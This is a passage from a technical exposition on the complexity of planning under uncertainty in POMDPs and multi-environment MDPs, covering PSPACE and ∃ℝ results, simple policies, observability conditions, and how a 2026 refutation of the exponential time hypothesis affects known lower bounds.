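For the upper bound, the algorithm tracks the current state and the set of environments that are still possible. Twenty environments have about a million non-empty subsets, and the number roughly doubles with each added environment, so storing them all soon becomes infeasible. But the set can only shrink, so the algorithm can deal with one set at a time. For each transition that rules out an environment, it calls itself on the smaller set to determine whether the planner can win from there, and marks the transition as a win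 or a loss. The remaining problem has polynomial size and a fixed set of environments. The calls are never nested more deeply than the number of environments, and the algorithm can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. In a POMDP, by contrast, the set of possible states can grow again, so the process can cycle through exponentially many sets.

Although the algorithm needs only polynomial memory to decide whether a winning policy exists, the smallest such policy may need memory exponential in the number of environments. Van der Vegt and colleagues therefore compute policies with a different method, which explores the pairs of states and sets gradually. It finds states that are certainly winning by treating every unexplored pair as a loss, and a set that contains all the winning states by treating every unexplored pair as a win. Their prototype, built on the model checker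 Storm, outperformed two POMDP methods that search for policies that use little memory. The model also covers some well-known POMDP test problems, such as RockSample, in which a rover does not know which rocks are worth examining.

In 2024, Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges extended PSPACE-completeness to almost-sure Rabin objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for parity objectives. It also starts by finding the transitions that rule out an environment and marking each one as a win or a loss. It then finds the largest set W of states from which the planner could win almost surely in each environment separately without leaving W.

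A single policy then wins from every state in W, even though the planner does not know the environment. The planner follows a winning policy for each environment in turn, each for as many steps as W has states. If the process is then in an end-component where the current policy would stay and win in its own environment, the planner keeps to that policy for ever. Suppose it is following the policy for environment 1 but the true environment is 2. If the process stays in the component, the same numbers recur as in environment 1, so the planner wins. If the process leaves, it takes a transition that is impossible in environment 1, and within W all such transitions lead to a win.

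For n states, k environments and m actions, the algorithm takes on the order of n⁴ · k · m · 2^k steps, which is polynomial for any fixed k. The policy needs at most nk · 2^k memory states. The algorithm does not use the exact probabilities, so if two environments allow the same transitions, it can ignore one of them.

### Winning limit-surely with any number of environments

For limit-sure winning, the probabilities do matter, but only in whether they differ between environments. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value is one is also PSPACE-complete, and in P for a fixed number of environments. Their proof considers a planner who picks at random among all actions that never leave the limit-sure winning states. The process eventually stays in some end-component of the true environment, and there are three cases:

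- The component is not an end-component in some other environment. The process would eventually have left it there, so after a long stay the planner can discard that environment.
- All the environments share the component, but some transition has different probabilities in different environments. The planner can sample this transition to find out which group of environments contains the true one.
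- All the environments share the component and behave identically in it. The planner can learn nothing more there, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it can win almost surely without knowing the environment.

In the first two cases the planner has fewer environments left, so the algorithm can call itself on a smaller problem. The main difficulty is the order in which to discard environments. With three makes of machine, an action that tests for make A might ruin a machine of make B. The planner can safely test for an environment only if the test keeps the process in states from which it can still win limit-surely in all the others. The algorithm therefore removes each environment in turn, computes the limit-sure winning states for the rest, and looks for places where the planner can win almost surely in the removed environment without leaving those states. If the planner can reach such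 a place almost surely in every environment, it wins limit-surely.

The planner may need a long time to succeed even when the value is one. If two environments differ only by 0.001 in the probability of one transition, the bound above requires about 9 million samples for an error of 1%. If they differ by 0.1, about 900 samples are enough, but the algorithm gives the same answer in both cases.

### Why randomisation helps only below one

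Bordais and Raskin call the worst-case value the universal semantics and the prior-weighted value the prior semantics. They prove that the universal value is one exactly when the prior value is one, for any prior that gives every environment positive weight. A policy that fails with probability δ on average fails with probability at most δ/w in an environment of weight w. With three equally likely environments, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time on average succeeds at least 97% of the time in each.

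This also explains why a planner does not need randomisation when the value is one. Given a prior, some deterministic policy does as well on average as any randomised one, as in any POMDP. If that average is close to one, the policy's probability of success is close to one in every environment. Chatterjee and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough for such policies.

At lower values, a good average no longer guarantees a good worst case. For example, the owner with one repair and no test can guarantee 0.5 only by tossing a coin.

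### Estimating values below one

With a fixed number of environments, it is easy to decide whether the value is one, but not whether it reaches some lower threshold. Raskin and Sankur prove that the threshold question is NP-hard for two environments, by reducing from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal products. The process has one step for each number v, at which the planner assigns v to group A or group B. In environment 1, if the planner assigns v to group A, the process continues with probability 1/v and otherwise goes to the goal. If the planner assigns v to group B, the process always continues. In environment 2, the groups swap roles. The planner loses if the process gets through all the steps without reaching the goal.

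The probability of losing is then 1 divided by the product of the numbers in group A in environment 1, and 1 divided by the product of the numbers in group B in environment 2. If V is the product of all the numbers, these two probabilities multiply to 1/V. Their average is therefore at least 1/√V, with equality only if the two products are equal. Randomising does not help, because an average over several splits cannot be lower than the best of them. So the planner can keep the probability of losing to at most 1/√V in both environments exactly when an equal split exists.

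The numbers 2, 3 and 6 split into {2, 3} and {6}, so the planner loses with probability 1/6 in each environment. The numbers 2 and 8 have no equal split, so the planner cannot reach the target of 1/4. Its best policy is to separate them and toss a coin to decide which goes in group A, and it then loses with probability 5/16 in each environment. The process ends after one step per number, so the worst-case problem with two environments is also NP-hard over a finite horizon.

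Estimating the value is still decidable. Raskin and Sankur solved the gap problem, the approximate version of the threshold question, in double exponential space for two environments, and Chatterjee and colleagues did the same for any number of environments.

Their proofs show that a planner with limited memory can come within ε of any policy. They first merge the states of components where all the environments behave identically, since a planner could stay there for ever without learning anything. After enough steps, the process has most likely either provided many informative samples, which let the planner narrow down the environments, or reached an end-component that all the environments share, where the planner has nothing left to decide. These samples are harder to analyse than repeats of one test, because the policy can use earlier results to choose what to sample next. This makes them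 dependent, but their errors are uncorrelated, which is enough to bound the total error. The resulting limit on memory is double exponential. The algorithm writes the unknown policy as a system of polynomial equations of that size and checks whether the system has a solution.

Bordais and Raskin's algorithm needs much less space because it starts with the prior value and tracks the belief. In the small card game, suppose type 1 is the duplicated type. Each draw halves the odds of the wrong environment with probability 2/3 and doubles them with probability 1/3, so the logarithm of the odds falls on average. After 60 draws, odds that started even are typically about one in a million. Bordais and Raskin prove a similar result for every policy. After enough informative transitions, the probability of some environment very likely becomes tiny. The algorithm can then drop that environment, which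 changes the value by at most that environment's probability.

The number of informative transitions needed depends on how small the differences between probabilities can be. Probabilities with l binary digits can differ by as little as 2^(−l), and telling them apart can take a number of samples exponential in l. The algorithm therefore uses exponential space in general, but only polynomial space if the probabilities in the input are written in unary.

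Because the universal value equals the lowest prior value, the same method can estimate it by trying a fine grid of priors and keeping the lowest result. The bounds are the same as for a single prior, which improves on double exponential space. A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely even for the prior value, because with two environments, a few estimates of the prior value are enough to find the universal value. By Raskin and Sankur's result, such an algorithm would therefore imply P = NP.

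The method also applies to some POMDPs whose hidden state changes. Bordais and Raskin prove that uncertainty about the state never rises on average exactly when a planner who knows the current state always knows the next one after seeing the observation. One example of a POMDP with this property is a robot that doesn't know which room it started in but whose moves have predictable effects. If the observations also show whether the objective is met, one can turn such a POMDP into a multi-environment MDP with one environment for each possible starting state. The new problem can be exponentially larger. Checking whether a POMDP has the property takes polynomial time.

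### The exact threshold

The threshold question is harder to answer exactly, partly because the best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose that after each draw in the small card game there is a 10% chance that the planner must guess immediately. The best policy is to keep drawing until forced to guess, then guess the type that is ahead, which succeeds with probability about 0.81 in both environments. The lead can become arbitrarily large, so a policy with finitely many memory states will sometimes lose track of which type is ahead. Raskin and Sankur prove for a similar example that no finite-memory policy does as well as the best policy.

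They show that polynomial space is enough to decide whether a planner with at most K memory states, with K written in unary, can reach given probabilities in two environments. For unrestricted policies, solving the gap problem with smaller and smaller tolerances answers the question unless the value exactly equals the threshold. In that case, the answer depends on whether some policy attains the value, as in the game with the missing card, or policies only approach it, as in the game with the duplicate. The algorithms for almost-sure winning can decide this when the threshold is one. For lower thresholds, neither Chatterjee and colleagues nor Bordais and Raskin give an algorithm for the exact question or prove that none exists.

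## Does restricting the planner to simple policies make the problem easier?

The best policy for a POMDP may need a separate action for each of exponentially many histories. A planner can instead search only for policies with little memory. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. A finite-state controller adds a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each action and observation.

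Simple policies are easy to check because, once the controller is fixed, the process is a Markov chain over pairs of a state and a memory state. The discounted values solve one linear equation per pair, so 50 states and four memory states give 200 equations. A deterministic controller of limited size is therefore a short witness, and deciding whether a good enough one exists is in NP, even without a time limit. The same question is undecidable for unrestricted policies.

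The cost of the restriction depends on the problem. Suppose the workshop's machine starts sound in its locked housing, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Memory states | Value |
|---|---|---|
| always run | 1 | 3.31 |
| repair at random, about 30% of the time | 1 | 3.51 |
| run and repair on alternate days | 2 | 5.26 |
| run when sound, repair when worn | owner must see the state | 6.90 |

No policy that relies only on the noise from the housing does better than alternating, so two memory states are enough here. But no algorithm can compute, for every POMDP, how much memory is enough. If such an algorithm existed, a planner could search all controllers of that size and answer the undecidable questions.

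### One action for all states that look alike

Checking a policy is easy, but finding the best one is hard because the Bellman equation no longer applies. A memoryless policy has one entry per observation, but an observation has no value independent of the policy. After hearing the machine turn, the owner's possible earnings depend on how likely the machine is to be worn, which depends on how often the policy repairs it. The best memoryless policy also depends on where the process starts. This policy repairs about 30% of the time if the machine starts sound, but about 49% of the time if it starts worn.

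A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the search is NP-hard:

1. Chance picks one of the m clauses. Each clause has three states, one for each of its literals.
2. In each state, the planner observes only the name of the variable and chooses true or false.
3. If the choice makes the literal true, the process pays 1 and stops. Otherwise it moves to the clause's next literal, or stops without paying after the third.

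With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this takes 1,201 states, including a final one. A deterministic memoryless policy must give a variable the same truth value in every clause, so it is a truth assignment, and the policy's value is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Some such policy has value 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A planner with memory could give a variable different truth values in different clauses. In the clauses (y ∨ x ∨ w) and (z ∨ ¬x ∨ w), it could satisfy both by making x true after seeing y and false after seeing z.

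The proof has the same form as the one for Markov policies in multi-environment MDPs, with hidden clauses in place of environments. Randomising does not help, because each run visits a variable at most once, so a randomised policy's value is an average over truth assignments. Håstad's theorem then implies that even finding a memoryless policy with at least 90% of the value of the best one is NP-hard.

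Michael Littman proved in 1994 that planning with deterministic memoryless policies is NP-complete. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, also credit the 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for this result. For finite horizons, they cite work from 2000 by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues, which shows that the problem stays NP-complete if the policy may also use the time, and becomes PSPACE-complete only if it may use the history.

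### Randomised policies

In an ordinary MDP, randomising never raises the best attainable value, but it can help a memoryless planner who cannot see the state. Let y be the probability that the owner runs the machine on any day when it is still turning. A broken machine earns nothing, so only the values of the other two states are unknown:

v(sound) = y · (1 + 0.45 v(sound) + 0.45 v(worn)) + (1 − y) · 0.9 v(sound),

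v(worn) = y · (1 + 0.45 v(worn)) + (1 − y) · 0.9 v(sound).

Solving these equations gives

v(sound) = y / (0.1 + 0.2025y²).

Always running the machine (y = 1) is worth 3.31. The maximum is at y = √0.1/0.45 ≈ 0.703, where the value is √10/0.9 ≈ 3.51. The optimal y and its value are both irrational, although every number in the model is rational. Running the machine 70% of the time does almost as well, so the irrational optimum matters only when the target value is extremely close to the maximum.

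In general, the coefficients of the equations are linear in the action probabilities. By Cramer's rule, the value is then a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of equations. Asking whether some policy is worth at least c means asking whether a polynomial inequality has a real solution. For the machine, the inequality is

y ≥ c · (0.1 + 0.2025y²), with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

This puts the randomised memoryless problem in ∃ℝ. A quadratic with one unknown is easy to solve, but a larger POMDP has many unknown probabilities that are multiplied together.

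Vlassis and colleagues study an extreme case, a planner that draws every action from one fixed distribution and ignores all observations. If the policy must be deterministic, the planner can evaluate each action in turn, so the problem is in P. They prove that allowing randomisation makes the problem NP-hard.

Their proof starts from the independent set problem, which asks for k vertices of a graph, no two of them linked. The states are the vertices, and each action moves the process to one vertex. The planner incurs a cost whenever it chooses the current vertex or one linked to it. It can keep this cost low by spreading its choices evenly over a set of unlinked vertices. By the theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest possible cost is a known constant plus 1/m, where m is the size of the largest such set. In the robust problem with a common factor, nature chose a distribution over vertices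 in the same way.

They also show that the problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Suppose a machine has one of two hidden leaks, equally likely, which cost 2 and 3 a day until the owner makes the matching repair. Each day the owner tries the first repair with probability π and otherwise the second, without learning whether it worked. At γ = 0.9 the expected cost is

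1/(0.1 + 0.9π) + 1.5/(1 − 0.9π),

and its minimum, at π ≈ 0.44, is (√2 + √3)²/2.2 ≈ 4.50. To decide whether the owner can keep the cost to at most c, one has to compare √2 + √3 with √(2.2c). With n leaks, the sum has n square roots. This looks like a job for a calculator, but nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to tell which side is larger. The comparison is not known to be in NP, so a proof that the planning problem is in NP would settle an old question about arithmetic.

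### Parametric MDPs

In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, and the same parameter may appear in many states. If there are no actions to choose, it is a parametric Markov chain. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of simulating a die with two biased coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. One can then ask which values of x and y make the die show a two at least 15% of the time.

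Finding a good randomised memoryless policy is equivalent to finding good parameters for a Markov chain. In the locked housing, the owner cannot tell the sound state from the worn state, so y appears in the equations for both. It can be either an action probability or an unknown parameter of a Markov chain. Conversely, suppose a chain leaves several states one way with probability x and another way with probability 1 − x. Giving all these states the same observation and two actions makes x the planner's probability of taking the first action. For a controller with several memory states, each pair of an observation and a memory state gets its own parameters.

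The robust problem with the unknown alloy also fits this model, with p as the parameter. Nature chooses p to make the outcome worse, while a memoryless planner chooses its own parameters to improve it, but both look for real numbers that satisfy a polynomial inequality.

Any polynomial inequality can be turned into a question of this kind. For example, (2x² − 1)² ≤ 0 has only one solution between 0 and 1, which is x = 1/√2. Expanding it gives 4x⁴ − 4x² + 1 ≤ 0. The negative term is a problem because probabilities cannot be negative, but −x² equals x(1 − x) + (1 − x) − 1. Substituting this and dividing by 12 gives

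x⁴/3 + x(1 − x)/3 + (1 − x)/3 ≤ 1/4.

The left side is the probability of reaching a trap by one of three equally likely routes. The first route has four states, and the process continues from each with probability x. The second has two states, and the process continues from one with probability x and from the other with probability 1 − x. The third has one state, and the process continues from it with probability 1 − x. If the process fails to continue at any state, it never reaches the trap. A planner that cannot tell the seven states apart can keep the risk to 1/4 only by choosing one action with probability x = 1/√2 exactly.

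Junges and colleagues prove that, for parametric Markov chains, it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a goal at least c. This holds even if every transition probability is a constant, a parameter x or 1 − x. Choosing a randomised memoryless policy for a POMDP, or a controller with a fixed number of memory states, is therefore also ∃ℝ-complete. If the probability must be strictly above c, they prove only NP-hardness. The difference matters in the trap example, where the planner can bring the risk down to 1/4 but never below it.

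If an opponent picks actions after the parameters are set, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete for both strict and non-strict thresholds. But if the number of parameters is fixed, the problem is in P for Markov chains and in NP for MDPs, whether the planner or an opponent picks the actions.

### Success with probability close to one

Exact probabilities matter less if the planner only has to succeed with probability one or arbitrarily close to one. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare the complexity of reaching a goal with and without a limit on memory.

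| Requirement | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| succeed almost surely | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| succeed limit-surely | undecidable | NP-complete |
| succeed with probability at least c | undecidable | ∃ℝ-complete |

Whether a memoryless policy succeeds almost surely depends only on which actions it ever uses for each observation. If some policy succeeds, choosing among the same actions with equal probability also succeeds, so the list of actions for each observation is a short witness that a successful policy exists.

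Limit-sure success needs a different kind of witness. Consider again the hidden device that becomes ready with probability 1/2 on each day of waiting and that the planner can use only once. A memoryless planner can use it with probability ε each day, and then succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)/(1 + ε),

which is about 98% for ε = 0.01. Smaller values of ε bring this as close to one as desired. But at ε = 0 the planner waits for ever and never succeeds, so the limit of these policies is useless as a witness.

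Asadi and colleagues instead give each action a rank and let the planner take an action of rank k with probability proportional to ε^k. In this example, waiting has rank 0 and using the device has rank 1. Suppose the planner must also unlock the device after it becomes ready, and that unlocking it too early or using it while locked ruins it. The planner must then unlock the device much less often than it waits, and use it much less often than it unlocks it. If waiting, unlocking and using the device have ranks 0, 1 and 2, and ε is 0.01, the planner waits on nearly all days, unlocks the device on 1% of them and uses it on 0.01%. It succeeds about 97% of the time, and smaller values of ε again bring the probability of success closer to one.

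If a memoryless policy can succeed limit-surely, there is a suitable set of ranks of polynomial size that a computer can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. The 3-SAT construction above shows that the problem is also NP-hard, since the construction's best value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise.

### Where ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE

John Canny proved that ∃ℝ lies within PSPACE with an algorithm he published in 1988. Whether ∃ℝ equals NP is still open. Even a rational solution can have exponentially many digits, which would make it too long to serve as an NP witness.

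Until 2026, PSPACE was the best known upper bound for planning with randomised memoryless policies. Finite-horizon planning with unrestricted policies is PSPACE-complete, so it was possible that the restriction did not lower the problem's complexity. In February, *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (Andrews, Garg and Schost, 2026) improved the bound for the corresponding question about complex solutions. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the real case as an open question.

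The first level of the counting hierarchy is PP, and at each further level a program can also consult a solver for problems in the level below. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that ∃ℝ lies in this hierarchy, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". According to Meiburg, OpenAI's proof places ∃ℝ at level 26. Meiburg's own paper, which ChatGPT had largely written by 29 September, places ∃ℝ at level 4. The paper also lowers the bound for sums of square roots from level 4 to level 2.

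Meiburg's proof first combines the constraints into a single polynomial that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. It then alters the polynomial slightly so that it has at most 5^n critical points, where n is the number of unknowns and a critical point is one where all the first partial derivatives are zero. The constraints have a solution exactly when the altered polynomial is below a certain threshold at one of its real critical points.

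There are too many points to examine one by one, so the proof assigns each point a number and multiplies the numbers. The number is negative for real points below the threshold and positive for other real points. Non-real points come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor, so the product is negative exactly when an odd number of real points are below the threshold. An even number of such points would make the product positive and be missed, so the proof adds random conditions that make it likely that only one counts. The product can have exponentially many digits, but a program with access to the lower levels can find its sign from its remainders after division by short numbers.

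Finding a randomised memoryless policy is unlikely to be as hard as finding an unrestricted one, because if the memoryless problem were PSPACE-hard, PSPACE would be contained in level 4 of the counting hierarchy, which few theorists expect. This does not provide a practical algorithm, and the problem is still NP-hard.

Both proofs also cover statements that alternate between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. One example is "there is a memoryless policy that earns at least c for all models in a linked uncertainty set." This statement has two layers of quantifiers, and Meiburg's bound for w layers is level 9w + 17, so deciding it lies at level 35 or below.

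## Which assumptions make these problems tractable again, and how firm are the lower bounds?

In the hardness proofs for hidden states, a clause stays hidden until the planner has made its choices. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that in the simplest of these proofs the planner never receives any information about the state. They ask how hard planning is when every observation is at least somewhat informative.

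### Observability

Let Ob be the distribution of the next observation that a planner with belief b expects, and let ‖ · ‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A POMDP is γ-observable if all beliefs b and b′ satisfy

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁.

Here γ is unrelated to the discount factor. If a sensor shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, then γ = 1/2, because the random readings have the same distribution under any two beliefs, and the true readings preserve half of the difference between them. For the machine in the locked housing, γ = 0, since a machine in good condition and a worn one make the same noise.

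The condition places no limits on the transitions. This suits many applications, such as machine maintenance, where the owner can buy a better sensor but cannot change how the machine wears. However, the condition requires at least as many possible observations as states.

It is not enough for every two states to produce different observations. Suppose there are three possible hidden clauses and four signals. At each step, chance picks one of two states for the true clause, and each state sends one of two signals at random:

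| Clause | Signals in one state | Signals in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six states share at most one signal, so the states are easy to tell apart from repeated samples. But all four signals are equally likely under every clause, so the planner never learns which clause is the true one. Golowich and colleagues use a larger version of this construction to show that planning remains hard under the weaker condition.

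### Why beliefs forget old evidence

Compare a planner that knows the whole history with a newcomer that starts from a uniform belief and sees only what happens from then on. One can measure their disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(b‖b′) = Σ_s b(s) · log(b(s)/b′(s)).

A transition never increases this, because it applies the same random step to both beliefs. After an observation, the average divergence is

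KL(b‖b′) − KL(Ob‖Ob′).

The second term measures how differently the two planners predicted the observation. Observability keeps it above zero for as long as their beliefs differ.

Suppose a sensor distinguishes a sound machine from a worn one with 80% accuracy, and the machine's condition does not change. One planner knows that the machine is sound, while a second planner initially thinks both conditions are equally likely. After five readings, four of them right, the second planner's odds are 4⁴/4 = 64 to 1, so it is 98.5% sure that the machine is sound. Each wrong reading moves its belief away from the first planner's, so the two beliefs converge only on average.

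The formula above guarantees only slow convergence, because the second term can be much smaller than the first. Golowich and colleagues therefore use another measure of disagreement, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step on average. With S states, the expected distance between the beliefs after t steps is at most a constant times

S · (1 − cγ⁴)^t,

where c is a positive constant.

### Planning over a short window

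The planner can now use only the last W actions and observations. It computes an approximate belief by starting from the uniform distribution W steps ago, then runs backward induction on windows instead of full histories. With A actions and O observations, there are at most (OA)^W windows.

If each reward is at most 1, an error of η in the belief changes the expected future reward by at most Hη, where H is the horizon. Over H steps these errors add up to at most H²η in the planner's estimate of the best value, and to the same amount again when it carries out the plan. An error of ε/(2H²) in each belief therefore keeps the total loss below ε. Since the belief error shrinks exponentially, a window of about log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ steps is enough, up to a constant factor, and the running time is

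H · (OA)^{C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴},

for some constant C, up to a polynomial factor. If γ is fixed and no other quantity exceeds K, this is K^{O(log K)}, which is quasipolynomial.

The constants make the guarantee useless in practice. With 50 states, 1,000 steps, γ = 1/2 and ε = 1 (out of a possible reward of about 1,000), the window would be about 295 steps if c were 1. The proof gives c = 2^(−40), which makes the window longer than 10^14 steps.

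### Guessing the state from one observation

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) shows that a wider class of POMDPs also has quasipolynomial algorithms. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly random, guesses the state correctly from the current observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The machine in the locked housing is 1/2-decodable, because the rule can guess "broken" when the machine is silent and toss a coin between "sound" and "worn" when it is turning. Every γ-observable POMDP is also γ²/9-decodable.

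In a decodable POMDP, beliefs don't have to forget. If two states always look alike and never change, evidence from the first day matters for ever. The algorithm handles this by storing a short summary of the old evidence:

1. After each observation, the planner makes a guess by the rule. One can imagine a hidden coin that, with probability ρ/2 at each step, marks the guess as certainly right. The planner never sees the marks.
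2. The probability that W steps pass without a mark is at most (1 − ρ/2)^W, so the planner can assume that there has been a mark in the last W steps.
3. If the planner knew when the last mark occurred, it could start from the guessed state and compute its belief from the later actions and observations. Its actual belief is a mixture of these W possible beliefs.
4. The planner therefore stores only the last W steps and the W weights of the mixture, rounded to a grid.

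A window of (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε) steps is enough. For ρ = 1/2 and the same horizon and tolerance as before, that is 61 steps. The table is still far too large to compute, but its size is quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ.

Decodability is also easier to check than observability. A linear program finds the best guessing rule and the largest possible ρ, whereas Dobson and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the largest γ for which a POMDP is observable. ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related condition, and Dobson and colleagues extended that strategy to decodability.

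### Separated environments

A multi-environment MDP with L environments is 1/L-decodable, because the planner sees the state and can guess the environment at random. This helps little when L is large. With two or more environments, the problem is never observable, because it has more hidden states than observations, so the planner has to gather evidence about the environment from the transitions.

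Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study environments that are δ-strongly separated. For every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two environments are at least δ apart in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the small card game, the duplicated type comes up with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, so δ = 1/3.

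Let p and q be the distributions of the next state in two environments. Their overlap

Σ_s′ √(p(s′) · q(s′))

is at most 1 − δ²/2. The overlaps of successive steps multiply, even if the planner chooses its actions in response to what it sees. After t steps, the probability that the likeliest environment is not the true one is therefore at most

L · e^(−δ²t/2).

This is at most ε after 2 ln(L/ε)/δ² steps. In the card game with ε = 0.01, that is 96 draws, close to the 83 from Hoeffding's inequality. With δ = 1/2 and the same ε, ten environments take 56 steps and a thousand take 93, because the step count grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. Reducing δ to 0.1 has a much larger effect, raising the count for ten environments to 1,382 steps.

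Once the planner has very likely identified the environment, it faces an ordinary MDP. The algorithm first solves each environment separately. For the steps up to the threshold, it runs backward induction over all histories, and after that it follows the optimal policy for the likeliest environment. The first phase is not free exploration, since rewards count from the start. With S states and A actions, the running time is

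(SA)^{2 log(L/ε)/δ²},

up to a polynomial factor. With ten states, two actions and a threshold of 56 steps, there are about 10^73 histories. Extending the horizon from 60 steps to 6,000 doesn't lengthen the first phase.

Strong separation is a demanding condition. It fails in the workshop example, where the two makes of machine behave identically when they are sound, so δ is 0. Chen and colleagues show that a similar algorithm works if the environments are separated only along the path of an optimal policy.

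### Lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis

Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and assuming P ≠ NP is probably not enough to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If a problem with a quasipolynomial-time algorithm were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have such an algorithm, which few theorists expect. The lower bounds instead rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^{cn}.

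Golowich and colleagues turn a formula into a POMDP that runs many trials. In each trial, a hidden clause is drawn at random and the planner sets all the variables, one block at a time. If the clause is false at the end of any trial, the planner earns nothing. Each observation shows the entire state with probability γ and a random state otherwise.

In an example with γ = 1/2, the formula has 200 variables and 800 clauses. Each action sets ten variables, so there are 1,024 actions and a trial lasts 20 steps. The planner usually learns the clause early and can then often satisfy just that clause. But with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, all 20 observations are random. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a trial with only random observations fails with probability at least 1/800. After 840 million trials, the probability that the planner has never failed is at most 37%, compared with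 100% for a satisfiable formula.

This POMDP has about 5 × 10^13 states, while the formula has about 10^60 possible assignments. Setting variables in blocks keeps the POMDP small. Setting one variable per step would give blind trials a probability of 2^(−200), and setting all the variables in one step would require 2^200 actions.

In general, the POMDP's size K is about n⁷ · e^{2√(γn)}, so n is roughly (log K)²/(4γ). An algorithm that planned in time K^{o(log K/γ)}, with an exponent that grows more slowly than log K/γ, would solve 3-SAT in time 2^{o(n)}, contradicting ETH. Chen and colleagues similarly rule out time A^{o(log(1/ε)/δ²)} for separated environments under ETH.

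### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm decides k-SAT with n variables and m clauses, for any fixed k, in time

(n + m)^{O(1)} · 2^{O(n log log n / √log n)}.

The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. A computer-checked proof in Lean covers a slightly weaker bound. A day later, *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented another algorithm, also formalised in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

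The saving is small. For a million variables, √log n / log log n is about 1.4, so even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 700,000. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large the input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables. For the version that achieves the bound above, the number of variables and clauses must reach 2^131071, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Any formula that fits into a computer's memory is below both thresholds, so the algorithm tries every assignment.

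### What remains of the lower bounds

The lower bounds for observable and separated problems rest on an assumption now known to be false, so they prove nothing as stated. The reductions behind them are still correct and show what a faster planner would achieve.

| Problem | Status without ETH |
|---|---|
| γ-observable POMDPs, fixed γ | a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^{O(√n)} |
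| δ-separated environments, fixed δ | the same |
| γ or δ may shrink as the input grows | NP-hard |
| every two states differ, but beliefs need not | NP-hard |
| general POMDPs and multi-environment MDPs | PSPACE-hard |

The first row follows from the size of the POMDP, since any fixed power of K is 2^{O(√n)} when γ is fixed. A running time of 2^{O(√n)} would be far faster than the new algorithm's, since for a million variables √n is 1,000, compared with the 700,000 above.

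A weaker assumption about 3-SAT gives a weaker lower bound. Suppose that 3-SAT needs time 2^{n^a} for some a below 1. Since n is about (log K)² for fixed γ, planning then needs time

2^{c(log K)^{2a}}

for some c > 0. This is more than polynomial whenever a is above 1/2. With a = 0.99, the exponent of K falls only from about log K to (log K)^{0.98}. If the new algorithm is the best possible, the loss is smaller still, a factor of about √(log log K) / log log log K in the exponent. One would expect Chen and colleagues' bounds to weaken in the same way.

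But these weaker assumptions have little independent support. Theorists believe them largely for the same reason they believed ETH, which is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. The lower bounds for planning are now plausible conjectures that no longer follow from a standard hypothesis.

The NP-hardness results in the table need only P ≠ NP. For observable POMDPs, one can set γ = 1/n in the reduction above. The planner then sets one variable per step, and about 37% of the trials are blind, so polynomially many trials are enough. For separated environments, Chen and colleagues prove that approximating the value is NP-hard when δ and ε can shrink polynomially. A simple way to see this starts from the multi-environment MDP that has one environment for each of m clauses and lets the planner set n variables in turn. Attach a signal to every next state that names the clause with probability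 δ and is blank otherwise. Any two environments are then δ-separated. With δ = 1/(4nm), the signal helps the planner with probability at most 1/(4m). A satisfiable formula still gives a value of 1, and an unsatisfiable one gives at most

1 − 1/m + 1/(4m) = 1 − 3/(4m).

The PSPACE-hardness of general POMDPs and multi-environment MDPs never relied on ETH either.

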